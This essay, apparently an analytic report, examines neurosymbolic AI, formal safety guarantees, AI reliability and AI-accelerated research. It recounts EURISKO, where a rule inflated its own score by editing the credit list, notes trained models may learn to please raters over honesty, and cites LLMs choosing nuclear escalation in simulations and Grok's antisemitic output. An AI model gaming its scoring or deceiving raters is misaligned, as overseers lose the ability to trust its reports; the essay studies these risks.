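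More training data doesn't always help. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network learns only from examples of when to stop. A network that confuses the two, labelling pedestrians as red lights and vice versa, will still stop at all the right times, even if the training data contain every possible combination. If the same network is then used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians because the network labels them as red lights. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be just as misleading, since it would apply to whatever triggers the network's "pedestrian" symbol.

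*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler shortcut. A network can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by always predicting that P is false. For example, a car that never detects pedestrians satisfies the rule that it must slow down when it detects one.

Shortcuts do no damage if only the final answers matter and conditions never change. Otherwise, developers can reduce them in several ways, one of which is to check the rules before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a program that works out whether a set of rules allows only the intended concepts, and adds rules if it doesn't. This can't fix every task. In the digit example, adding anything to the rule would change what addition means.

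Developers can also label a few examples of each concept. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network turns each picture into a point in space and assigns a new picture to the concept whose labelled examples are nearest. Training rewards the network for obeying the rules and for keeping the labelled examples in the right place. With one labelled example per concept, a score that penalises missed concepts and false alarms rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes.

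Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, apply the same idea without designing a new training objective for each task. If the label is 10, nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 would fit, and their method favours the pair that looks most like the labelled examples. On an addition task, it recognised 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that had no labelled examples. On small sudoku boards, the figures were 99% and 32%.

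These are large gains for very little labelling, but handwritten digits are an easy case because examples of the same digit look much more alike than pedestrians do. According to Marconato and colleagues, researchers have tried four kinds of fix, including labelled examples, on a driving benchmark, and none removed every shortcut. In the worst case, developers would have to label every combination of concepts, and twenty yes-or-no concepts have about a million combinations.

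When developers can't remove a shortcut, they may still be able to detect it. They can train five to ten networks that all give the right answers and see which concepts the networks disagree about. If one network mistakes pedestrians for red lights and another does the reverse, developers can't trust either concept. Comparing networks helps because a single network usually shows no sign of the problem and tends to be very confident about its mistaken concepts.

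### A readable program with the wrong goal

A system can be too large for anyone to follow even if its symbols mean what they should. A trained mathematician could check any line of a 250,000-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could hold the whole argument in mind. Chiatti and colleagues make a related point about AlphaProof, whose proofs are fully explicit but whose reasons for choosing each step are hidden in a neural network.

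Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code, which people can read, can check a proof of any length. Size alone therefore does not prevent verification. That is enough for mathematics, where people know exactly which theorem they want. But if the specification might be wrong, someone has to understand what the system is doing to notice any error.

EURISKO, a symbolic program that Doug Lenat wrote before he started Cyc, shows what can go wrong. It ran on heuristics, explicit rules of thumb that suggested new ideas, including new heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical "worth". When an idea proved valuable, the program raised the worth of the heuristics listed as contributing to it, and it used high-worth heuristics more often.

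One heuristic the program created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't see why at first, but he eventually found that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery.

EURISKO had no neural network and every rule was readable, but a rule could still exploit the scoring system by editing the credit list. The program followed its scoring rules correctly, so a proof that it did would have succeeded. To rule out the exploit, someone would have had to think of it first and forbid rules from editing the list.

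The program was at least readable enough for Lenat to find the fault by looking at what the rule did, which would have been much harder with a network's weights. The heuristics could rewrite the program's code, including any safeguard he added, so he put a small part of the code where they couldn't change it, an early symbolic guardrail. But Lenat investigated only because the rule's worth was so high. In a much larger system, a rule that gained a little undeserved credit each time could easily go unnoticed.

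### What readability costs

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) tests how much a program can do without a neural network. The program, AlexNot, solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an older relative of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. AlexNot generates short programs that might turn each "before" into its "after", then keeps and varies the most promising ones. It favours programs that explain the examples accurately in the least code. A person can read the winning program and see what rule it uses.

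| System | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public set | 13.33% |
| NVARC, the neural winner of the 2025 contest | Private set | 24.03% |
| AlexNot combined with NVARC | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Semi-private set | 84.6% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. AlexNot's 13.33% was also measured on public puzzles, which makes it easier to tailor a program to them. NVARC's result comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and Gemini's from Google. The combined system seems to have gained several points over NVARC alone, which modestly supports the hybrid claim.

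Both new scores are low compared with those of the best LLMs. Gemini scored 84.6% ten months ago, more than six times AlexNot's score and nearly three times the combined score. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3, for which Case and Danger offer only a design sketch.

The comparison is a bit unfair to AlexNot, a two-person project that needs about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. This costs $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than the best contest entries of 2025. A bigger effort might well get further. Still, nobody has shown that a fully readable system can perform nearly as well as the best networks on problems like these. Case and Danger don't want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Combining AlexNot with a network raises the score but makes the system much less readable, because some answers then come from the network.

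Developers may be able to get readable results from a system they can't read. For example, people can inspect and test the code that Astra wrote for the ARC-AGI-3 games without understanding the network.

### Guaranteed safe AI

This is roughly the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, on a much larger scale. Their co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. They call it "guaranteed safe AI", and it doesn't require the AI itself to be symbolic or readable. It requires three things around the AI:

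- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or puts a firm upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The refund function had a specification and a proof but hardly needed a world model, because its rule was about the payment itself rather than what happens afterwards. A rule about later effects does need one. If an AI designs DNA sequences for a laboratory, for example, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, the specification would set the highest acceptable risk, and the verifier would have to show that a sequence's risk is within that limit before the laboratory could make it.

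Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom, and only the top three levels give a strong guarantee. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

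Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to check what other AI systems do in particular settings, such as running an electricity grid.

Andrew Dickson (2024) objects to the whole approach in the LessWrong post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers are in the physical world. The most feared threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems like the human body that are far too complicated to model accurately. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to use it. Anyone can check a mathematical proof on their own computer, but a guarantee about a physical machine is worthless until someone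 inspects the machine to see that it matches the description.

The 2024 paper came out before Dickson's post, but it answers several of these points. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably satisfies the specification within the model for n steps, then

P(the AI satisfies the specification in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

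Over 1,000 steps, this guarantees only 37% if ε = 0.001, but 99.9% if ε = 0.000001. So the argument works if somebody can show that ε is tiny, but Dickson doubts anyone can do this for biology or human society. Dalrymple and colleagues would limit n by having the AI stop, or switch to a safe backup, unless the verifier approves it again. They would also monitor it for signs that the model is wrong.

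They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI would need one to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably. This proves less than they need. The AI's model could be hidden in its weights, where people can't inspect it, and that would make it a poor basis for a guarantee. They admit that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both accurate and readable, so they suggest listing a range of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. But the wider the range, the fewer useful actions will meet that requirement. For example, a chatbot that has to be safe whatever its users do with its answers can't say much about chemistry.

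Their third reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least requires them to be written down, where others can challenge them. That's true, and it is an advantage over a developer's word that the tests went well, but writing the assumptions down doesn't make them more accurate.

Dickson's objection is much weaker against proofs of narrow rules. It is very strong against a proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless to people, since nobody has the necessary model of the human body. But it is possible to prove that a machine will refuse any sequence on a list of known pathogens, because that only involves comparing strings of letters. This proof doesn't cover pathogens that nobody has listed and, as Dickson says, it depends on the machine itself. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through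 the hardware, and propose devices that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

Progress since 2024 has mostly helped the verifier. The paper suggested that AI trained on mathematics might take over the expert work of writing formal proofs, and in 2026 AI systems were writing them for major open problems. AI systems have also begun to write world models, but the best examples so far are of small games with fixed rules. There has been no comparable breakthrough in writing specifications, which is often hard because people haven't decided what they want.

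## Are today's unreliable systems the more pressing danger?

Formal guarantees and AGI timelines mostly matter for systems that nobody has built yet. But people already rely on AI that makes things up and fails erratically. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus argued that such systems can do great damage without being anywhere near AGI.

### Mediocre AI with too much access

Marcus argues that power matters more than intelligence, because people of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history. As he put it, "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world". For software, he says, power usually means access. LLMs did little harm while only researchers knew about them, but by 2023 criminals had taken an interest and companies were connecting them to other software. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let LLMs operate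 almost any program.

Marcus called the result "mediocre AI" risk, meaning the risk from unreliable AI that many people use and that can reach many other systems. With enough users, even a very rare error happens often. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice about medicines once in a million conversations. A developer who tests it on 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of never seeing the problem. If people have a billion conversations with it every day, about 1,000 of them will include that advice.

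The essay also covers deliberate misuse. Marcus cites a Europol report on how criminals could use LLMs for phishing, fraud and terrorist propaganda, and he imagines AI-assisted terrorism leading to nuclear war or the release of a pathogen.

Accidents and crimes need different remedies. A more reliable LLM would give better medical advice, but it would also write better phishing emails. So even if symbolic components made LLMs reliable, they would remove only part of the danger Marcus describes.

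### Marcus's estimate of extinction

In a 2023 interview, Marcus declined to say how likely AI was to cause human extinction, answering "I don't know." According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but not a later one-sentence statement about "the risk of extinction". In the same interview, also published as Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, he described how someone might use AI to manipulate markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the dispute might escalate into nuclear war.

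By May 2025, Marcus thought a catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet, and he didn't expect AI to be malicious any time soon. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, he put the chance of extinction at "maybe 3%".

Marcus's reason was reckless leadership, not that he had become more impressed by AI. He named Elon Musk, whose company xAI had just released Grok 4. At the launch, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Grok was producing antisemitic messages at the time, and xAI was struggling to stop it. Marcus imagined a very powerful person, indifferent to the consequences, putting a poorly controlled AI in charge of a worldwide fleet of robots. Such an AI could be dangerous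 without being malicious or very intelligent.

This takes the 2023 argument to its limit, with access making up entirely for a lack of intelligence. But it has a large gap, because Marcus doesn't explain how such an AI would kill everyone rather than a great many people. He raised the same objection to other people's scenarios a year later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He also thought Musk had almost no chance of deploying a billion robots this decade. The 3% is better read as a sign of alarm than as a measurement.

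The same is true of most such numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of around 20% from Musk and 10% to 20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who calls all of them wild guesses. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% is for a "catastrophic outcome", which may fall short of extinction. Marcus is less worried than these three, but his 3% is still about one chance in 33.

In September 2026, Marcus told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, which is consistent with his estimate because it had no deadline. But in October he said that AI would cause deaths (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

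### How small errors add up

Unreliability matters more when an AI agent takes many actions in a row, because the chances of success at each step are multiplied together, as they were for RepV's verdicts on plans. If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, the agent has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per step.

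Failures often aren't independent. Suppose an agent fails at every step in one job out of a hundred and never fails in the others. Its average failure rate is 1% per step, but 99% of its jobs contain no failures. When errors cluster in a few difficult jobs like this, compounding the average rate across steps overestimates how many jobs will fail.

Checking and retrying change the result too. Suppose a checker catches a share d of the agent's errors and never rejects correct work, and the agent repeats a step until the checker accepts it. Each attempt is right with probability 1 − q, wrong but caught with probability qd, or wrong and missed with probability q(1 − d). Only the caught errors lead to another attempt, so the probability that a step ends in an error is

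e = q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

With q = 1%, the results are:

| Share of errors caught | Errors left per step | Chance of 100 steps without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

This is why a coding agent that runs tests can finish jobs it would fail at if it had to get everything right the first time. A proof checker such as Lean is even better than tests because it catches practically every invalid step.

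But the formula assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. If the agent makes the same mistake every time, a good checker can only stop the job, though that is still better than letting the mistake through. If the checker is another copy of the same LLM, it may miss the mistake too. Retrying also can't fix steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email or dropping a bomb.

### How often do current models get things wrong?

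Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often they guess. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no tools, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another LLM grades each answer, and the firm calculates

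hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, 20 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines to answer 15, its hallucination rate is 20/(20 + 5 + 15), or 50%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong. A model that got 95 right and guessed wrongly on the other 5 would have a rate of 100%.

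The table therefore includes the share of all questions that each model got wrong. I calculated these shares and the 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 from the published scores. The 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Date | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
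| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

The two years' results aren't strictly comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores. That makes the improvement since GPT-5 more impressive.

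But progress has been uneven. Carbon has more knowledge than Argon, Google's earlier model, but also guesses more. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI cut its rate from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The test allows no tools, so a database or code interpreter can't explain why Google's models guess so much less than their rivals. The most likely explanation is training. Jackson and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes hallucination partly to tests that reward a lucky guess more than "I don't know". If so, developers can reduce hallucination a great deal without symbolic components, at least on questions like these. But training a model to decline a question doesn't teach it the answer, and Argon got fewer than half of the questions right.

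The evidence on agents is less encouraging. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study tested 15 models on two benchmarks, using twelve measures of whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, fails predictably, and keeps its errors from becoming severe. It appeared in February, so it doesn't cover this autumn's models.

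An average failure rate can also hide how severe the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose one agent misspells a name in 1% of emails and another deletes a customer database in 0.01% of jobs. The second fails less often but is more dangerous, and the two need very different precautions. The review recommends measuring everything an agent does to reach its result, including whether it can recover from a mistake.

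### What caused the harm?

When an unreliable system does harm, the critics tend to blame its architecture. A fair way to test this is to ask whether a different kind of AI, more careful deployment, or more honest users would have prevented the harm.

Polymarket, a website where people bet on current events, publishes AI-generated timelines of the news beside some of its markets. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) describes an analysis of 152 markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. One timeline included the claim that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028, which she had never said, and cited a nonexistent Associated Press article. Another listed Josh Shapiro as losing his re-election bid in July 2025 and winning it that September. The researchers sent the Associated Press 353 links that supposedly led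 to its articles, and the agency confirmed that none was authentic.

Those timelines contained over 65,000 entries, so roughly one entry in 180 had a false Associated Press link. The errors clustered in markets about elections, so only almost a third of the markets with timelines had at least one, compared with about 90% if the errors had been spread evenly and independently. Someone who checked a few sports markets could easily have concluded that the feature worked.

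A short program could have caught most of these links by testing whether each page existed. Polymarket instead left the checking to its users, with a small warning that the summaries were experimental. Such a program is a symbolic component in the critics' sense, but programmers have known how to write one for decades. The harm therefore came from careless deployment of an erratic system, and it doesn't support the claim that new ideas are needed.

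Other errors were harder to catch. One entry said that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to Pravda Trump, part of a pro-Russian influence network. Code could have detected that the web address didn't belong to the Financial Times. But if the entry had correctly credited Pravda Trump, detecting that the story was false would have taken judgement about sources, which no simple rule supplies.

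False citations in court filings have a similar cause. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US cases with AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed penalties of more than $110,000 on lawyers for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. These figures need some caution because the article's headline hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Carbon contradicts the 11% that Artificial Analysis published. But if the trend is even roughly right, cases multiplied while models improved. More lawyers using AI, or more people looking for its mistakes, would explain the increase better than any change in the technology.

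The LLM invented the citations, but the lawyers submitted them to a judge. A lawyer can use a legal database to check in a minute that a case exists, and has a professional duty to do so. A real case that doesn't support the lawyer's argument is harder to catch, because someone has to read it.

Grok's antisemitic messages are weaker evidence for the critique than Marcus suggests. He doubts that anyone can align an AI through training data alone unless it can represent moral principles and reason about them. Yet he also writes that most other major LLMs don't behave like Grok unless someone works hard to make them. The architecture these models share can't explain that difference, but xAI's methods can. The company said that three small changes set off the behaviour, and Marcus himself infers from this that it was relying on trial and error.

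#### AI in war

The stakes are highest in weapons. On February 25, Marcus (2026) warned in *Code Red for Humanity?* against using generative AI to guide weapons without human supervision, writing that "one hallucination could ruin your whole planet". He cited a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put LLMs in charge of simulated nuclear crises. According to the press report Marcus quotes, several models chose the nuclear option in 95% of cases.

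That is alarming, but a system that escalates 95% of the time is consistently bad, not erratic. A symbolic guardrail could stop a model from launching anything, but making the model's reasoning more reliable wouldn't necessarily make it less likely to escalate.

Three days after Marcus's warning, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

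Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026), Dario Amodei says that a human makes the final decision and that he doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

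The public evidence doesn't settle what went wrong. If the intelligence was out of date, better reasoning might not have helped. A rule against attacking schools wouldn't have stopped the strike if the records didn't identify the building as a school. If officers relied too heavily on AI, the pace may have contributed. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at once, but their approval is a weak safeguard if each has only moments to give it. Such heavy reliance on AI would be a failure of deployment even if the software had worked as designed.

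In most of these cases, an unreliable model was part of the cause, and a more reliable one would have done less harm. That supports the first half of the reliability claim. But the most readily available remedies were ordinary ones, such as testing a link, reading a case or allowing more time for a decision.

### When the AI works well

AI systems can also be dangerous because they are competent. PHP is a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws on October 21, after security researchers found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation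 were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites.

SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by October 26 attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks. The researchers who found the flaws were trying to protect people, but the same models could also help attackers.

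None of this depended on an AI making a mistake. More reliable models would have been better at finding flaws, for both attackers and defenders. If symbolic components do make AI more reliable, they could increase this kind of danger.

Unreliability doesn't offer much protection either, because an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

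P = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. An AI that would be useless to an employer because it succeeds only 1% of the time could therefore still be very useful to a criminal. Attacks on software suit this approach because the attacker can test each attempt on a copy of the program.

Erratic advice protects better against misuse where testing is slow and expensive, as in biology, but even there an expert could discard many of the bad suggestions. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues more broadly that a model could be superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else. Such a model could help an expert design a biological weapon while failing most tests of general intelligence. On this view, the first society-wide disasters may come well before AGI, so doubts about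 AGI are no reason to dismiss them.

### Does worrying about one danger distract from the other?

In 2023, Marcus declined to treat today's unreliable systems as the more pressing danger. He wrote that the choice between current and future risks was "not an either/or situation" and that criticising people for worrying about the wrong one helped nobody. Similarly, doctors treat sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. He also called LLMs a dress rehearsal for later systems that might be harder to control.

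By 2026, Marcus had become much less tolerant of warnings about imminent superintelligence. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he complained that "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention" from cybercrime, misinformation and fake pornography made without the victim's consent. He also argued that the warnings had backfired by giving AI companies free advertising, attracting investors, and helping convince the US government that it had to have the technology, even for war. In September, he wrote that venture capitalists put in billions more every time someone shouts that AI will kill everyone.

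He could hold both views, since two problems can deserve attention even if the loudest campaign about one harms the other. His evidence for the backlash is weak, though. He describes investment following the warnings, but rising sales and improving models could also have attracted investors. To show that the warnings made a difference, he would need to estimate what investors would have done without them.

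Newport, in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, suggests another possible link between the two. He thinks AI companies excuse negligence because they believe they are building something godlike, and he expects the result to be "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". If he is right, both fear of superintelligence and hope for it make present harms worse.

The opposite answer is that the dangers overlap too much to rank one above the other. Transformer's article warns that debates about AGI can hide nearer threats, but it also calls the risks from AGI unique and terrifying. Marcus still wants society to prepare for AGI and says that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". The extinction scenario he describes involves a careless company and a poorly controlled AI with too much access. Those are present problems, and reducing them also makes that scenario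 less likely.

Today's systems are the more pressing danger if "pressing" means certain and immediate, because their harms are already happening and extinction is speculative. But Marcus's 3% chance of extinction, taken literally, is an expected loss of 240 million lives in a population of eight billion, far more than any harm described here. Anyone who accepts that estimate can't treat extinction as a distraction, and it shouldn't be used to rank the dangers at all by those who think it is meaningless.

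If the new-ideas claim is right, people will depend on systems like today's for many more years, so ordinary accidents and crimes will make up more of the total harm. Money and skilled people are limited either way. A researcher studying how to control a superintelligence isn't checking a hospital's chatbot, and much of that research would do little for the hospital.

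## If the critique is wrong, what follows for safety?

If neural networks are enough for AGI, either alone or with tools as simple as a code interpreter and a file of notes, the first consequence is less time for safety work. On the same invented inputs as before, lowering confidence in the new-ideas claim from 80% to 20% raises the chance of AGI by 2032 from 26% to 59% (0.03 + 0.56). A doctoral student who starts in 2027 would then probably finish too late to affect the first AGI.

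Second, nobody will have designed the system's inner workings. An engineer who writes a symbolic planner also writes down its goal. The developers of a network choose the training data and the rewards, and training finds weights that score well. Many sets of weights can score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards.

Marcus's copying experiment shows on a small scale that training examples can fit more than one rule. "Copy the input" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" both fit his four examples, and his networks learned the second rule. The same ambiguity applies to aims. If human raters reward an assistant for the answers they like best, and those are always the honest ones, then "be honest" and "say what the raters like" fit the training equally well. The two aims lead to different answers only when the raters are mistaken. So Marcus could be wrong about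 what networks can do and still have found a good reason not to trust them.

Safety methods therefore have to work on a network that already exists. They have to reveal what it has learned, correct it if necessary, and limit the damage if that fails.

### AI that helps to build AI

The time could be shorter still if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose an improvement in AI makes research faster, which brings a further improvement k times as large as the first, and so on. The total is

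1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. If k is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain, and if k is 0.9 it multiplies it by ten. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it, such as a shortage of chips. People call this process recursive self-improvement, though they often use the term more loosely for any use of AI in building AI.

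Nobody has measured k. The slow parts of research keep it down, for a reason known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

For example, if coding takes 40% of a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times faster. Even if coding were instant, the project would go only about 1.7 times faster.

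Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The median estimate in a poll of 130 research staff was that the latest model let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. But in August the company didn't believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

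In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this kind of measure so that the public can follow what happens inside AI companies, and says that outside evaluators will monitor the key figures. Until they do, the 26% is a company's rough estimate about itself. It also doesn't translate directly into speed. If Claude's 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times faster. The share's growth over those six months is more striking than its current size.

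In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But on November 29 the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports.

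These two statements are less contradictory than they sound. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which can be very useful without raising progress above its existing trend. Progress might also have slowed without that help, if each new gain is harder to find than the last. Still, the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while the November remark came in an interview.

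### Can AI choose good experiments?

Coding was the easy part of research to automate, but a researcher also needs taste, a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one component of taste. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single H100, a data-centre AI chip. The baseline was the best human attempt at each task, from a pool of 24 experts who had the same coding agent and budget.

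Each model's score measured how efficiently it used the chip. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

| Model | Multiplier (expert = 1) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Since December 2025, the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, a rate that would mean sixteenfold growth in a year. But the models' final scores, regardless of how long they took, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both can be true because scores rise quickly at first and then flatten out, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier.

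The tasks also suit AI because they have fast, reliable scoring, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

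Among 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. A defender of the new-ideas claim would cite this as support, but the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for anyone to invent something, so this result is weak evidence about whether AI could.

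*TasteVal* gives the models their problems, while *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether they can choose their own. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers later published in four areas of computing. The AI agents fell well short of the human communities. They could find the directions that researchers were working on, but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. The benchmark rewards agreement with what people later did, so a good idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. Even so, choosing an approach seems to be a bottleneck.

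Using the three-month doubling in one well-known forecasting model raises its probability of a runaway driven by research taste alone from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the trend on small, tidy tasks carries over to the largest training runs. Evidence from inside the companies suggests that research is somewhat faster, but not that a runaway is under way. Still, one component of research has gone from a weakness to a strength within a year, and the companies are trying to automate the rest. Sam Altman wants OpenAI to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

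Opinion can change just as quickly. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would need another decade to work properly. Wiblin notes that two months later, after trying the new coding agents, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A safety plan that waits for experts to agree that AGI is close may therefore leave very little time to act.

### What to do with less time

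If timelines are short, safety work has to produce results within a year or two, on networks like those companies already use. Much of it has to happen inside those companies or with their cooperation, because they have the newest models first. A new theory of machine minds would be useful, but less so than a better test that developers can run before their next release.

AI could do some of this work. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine Claude agents worked together on an open-ended safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a forum. According to The Next Web, they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents used a total of 800 hours, or nearly four days each, and about $18,000 of computing.

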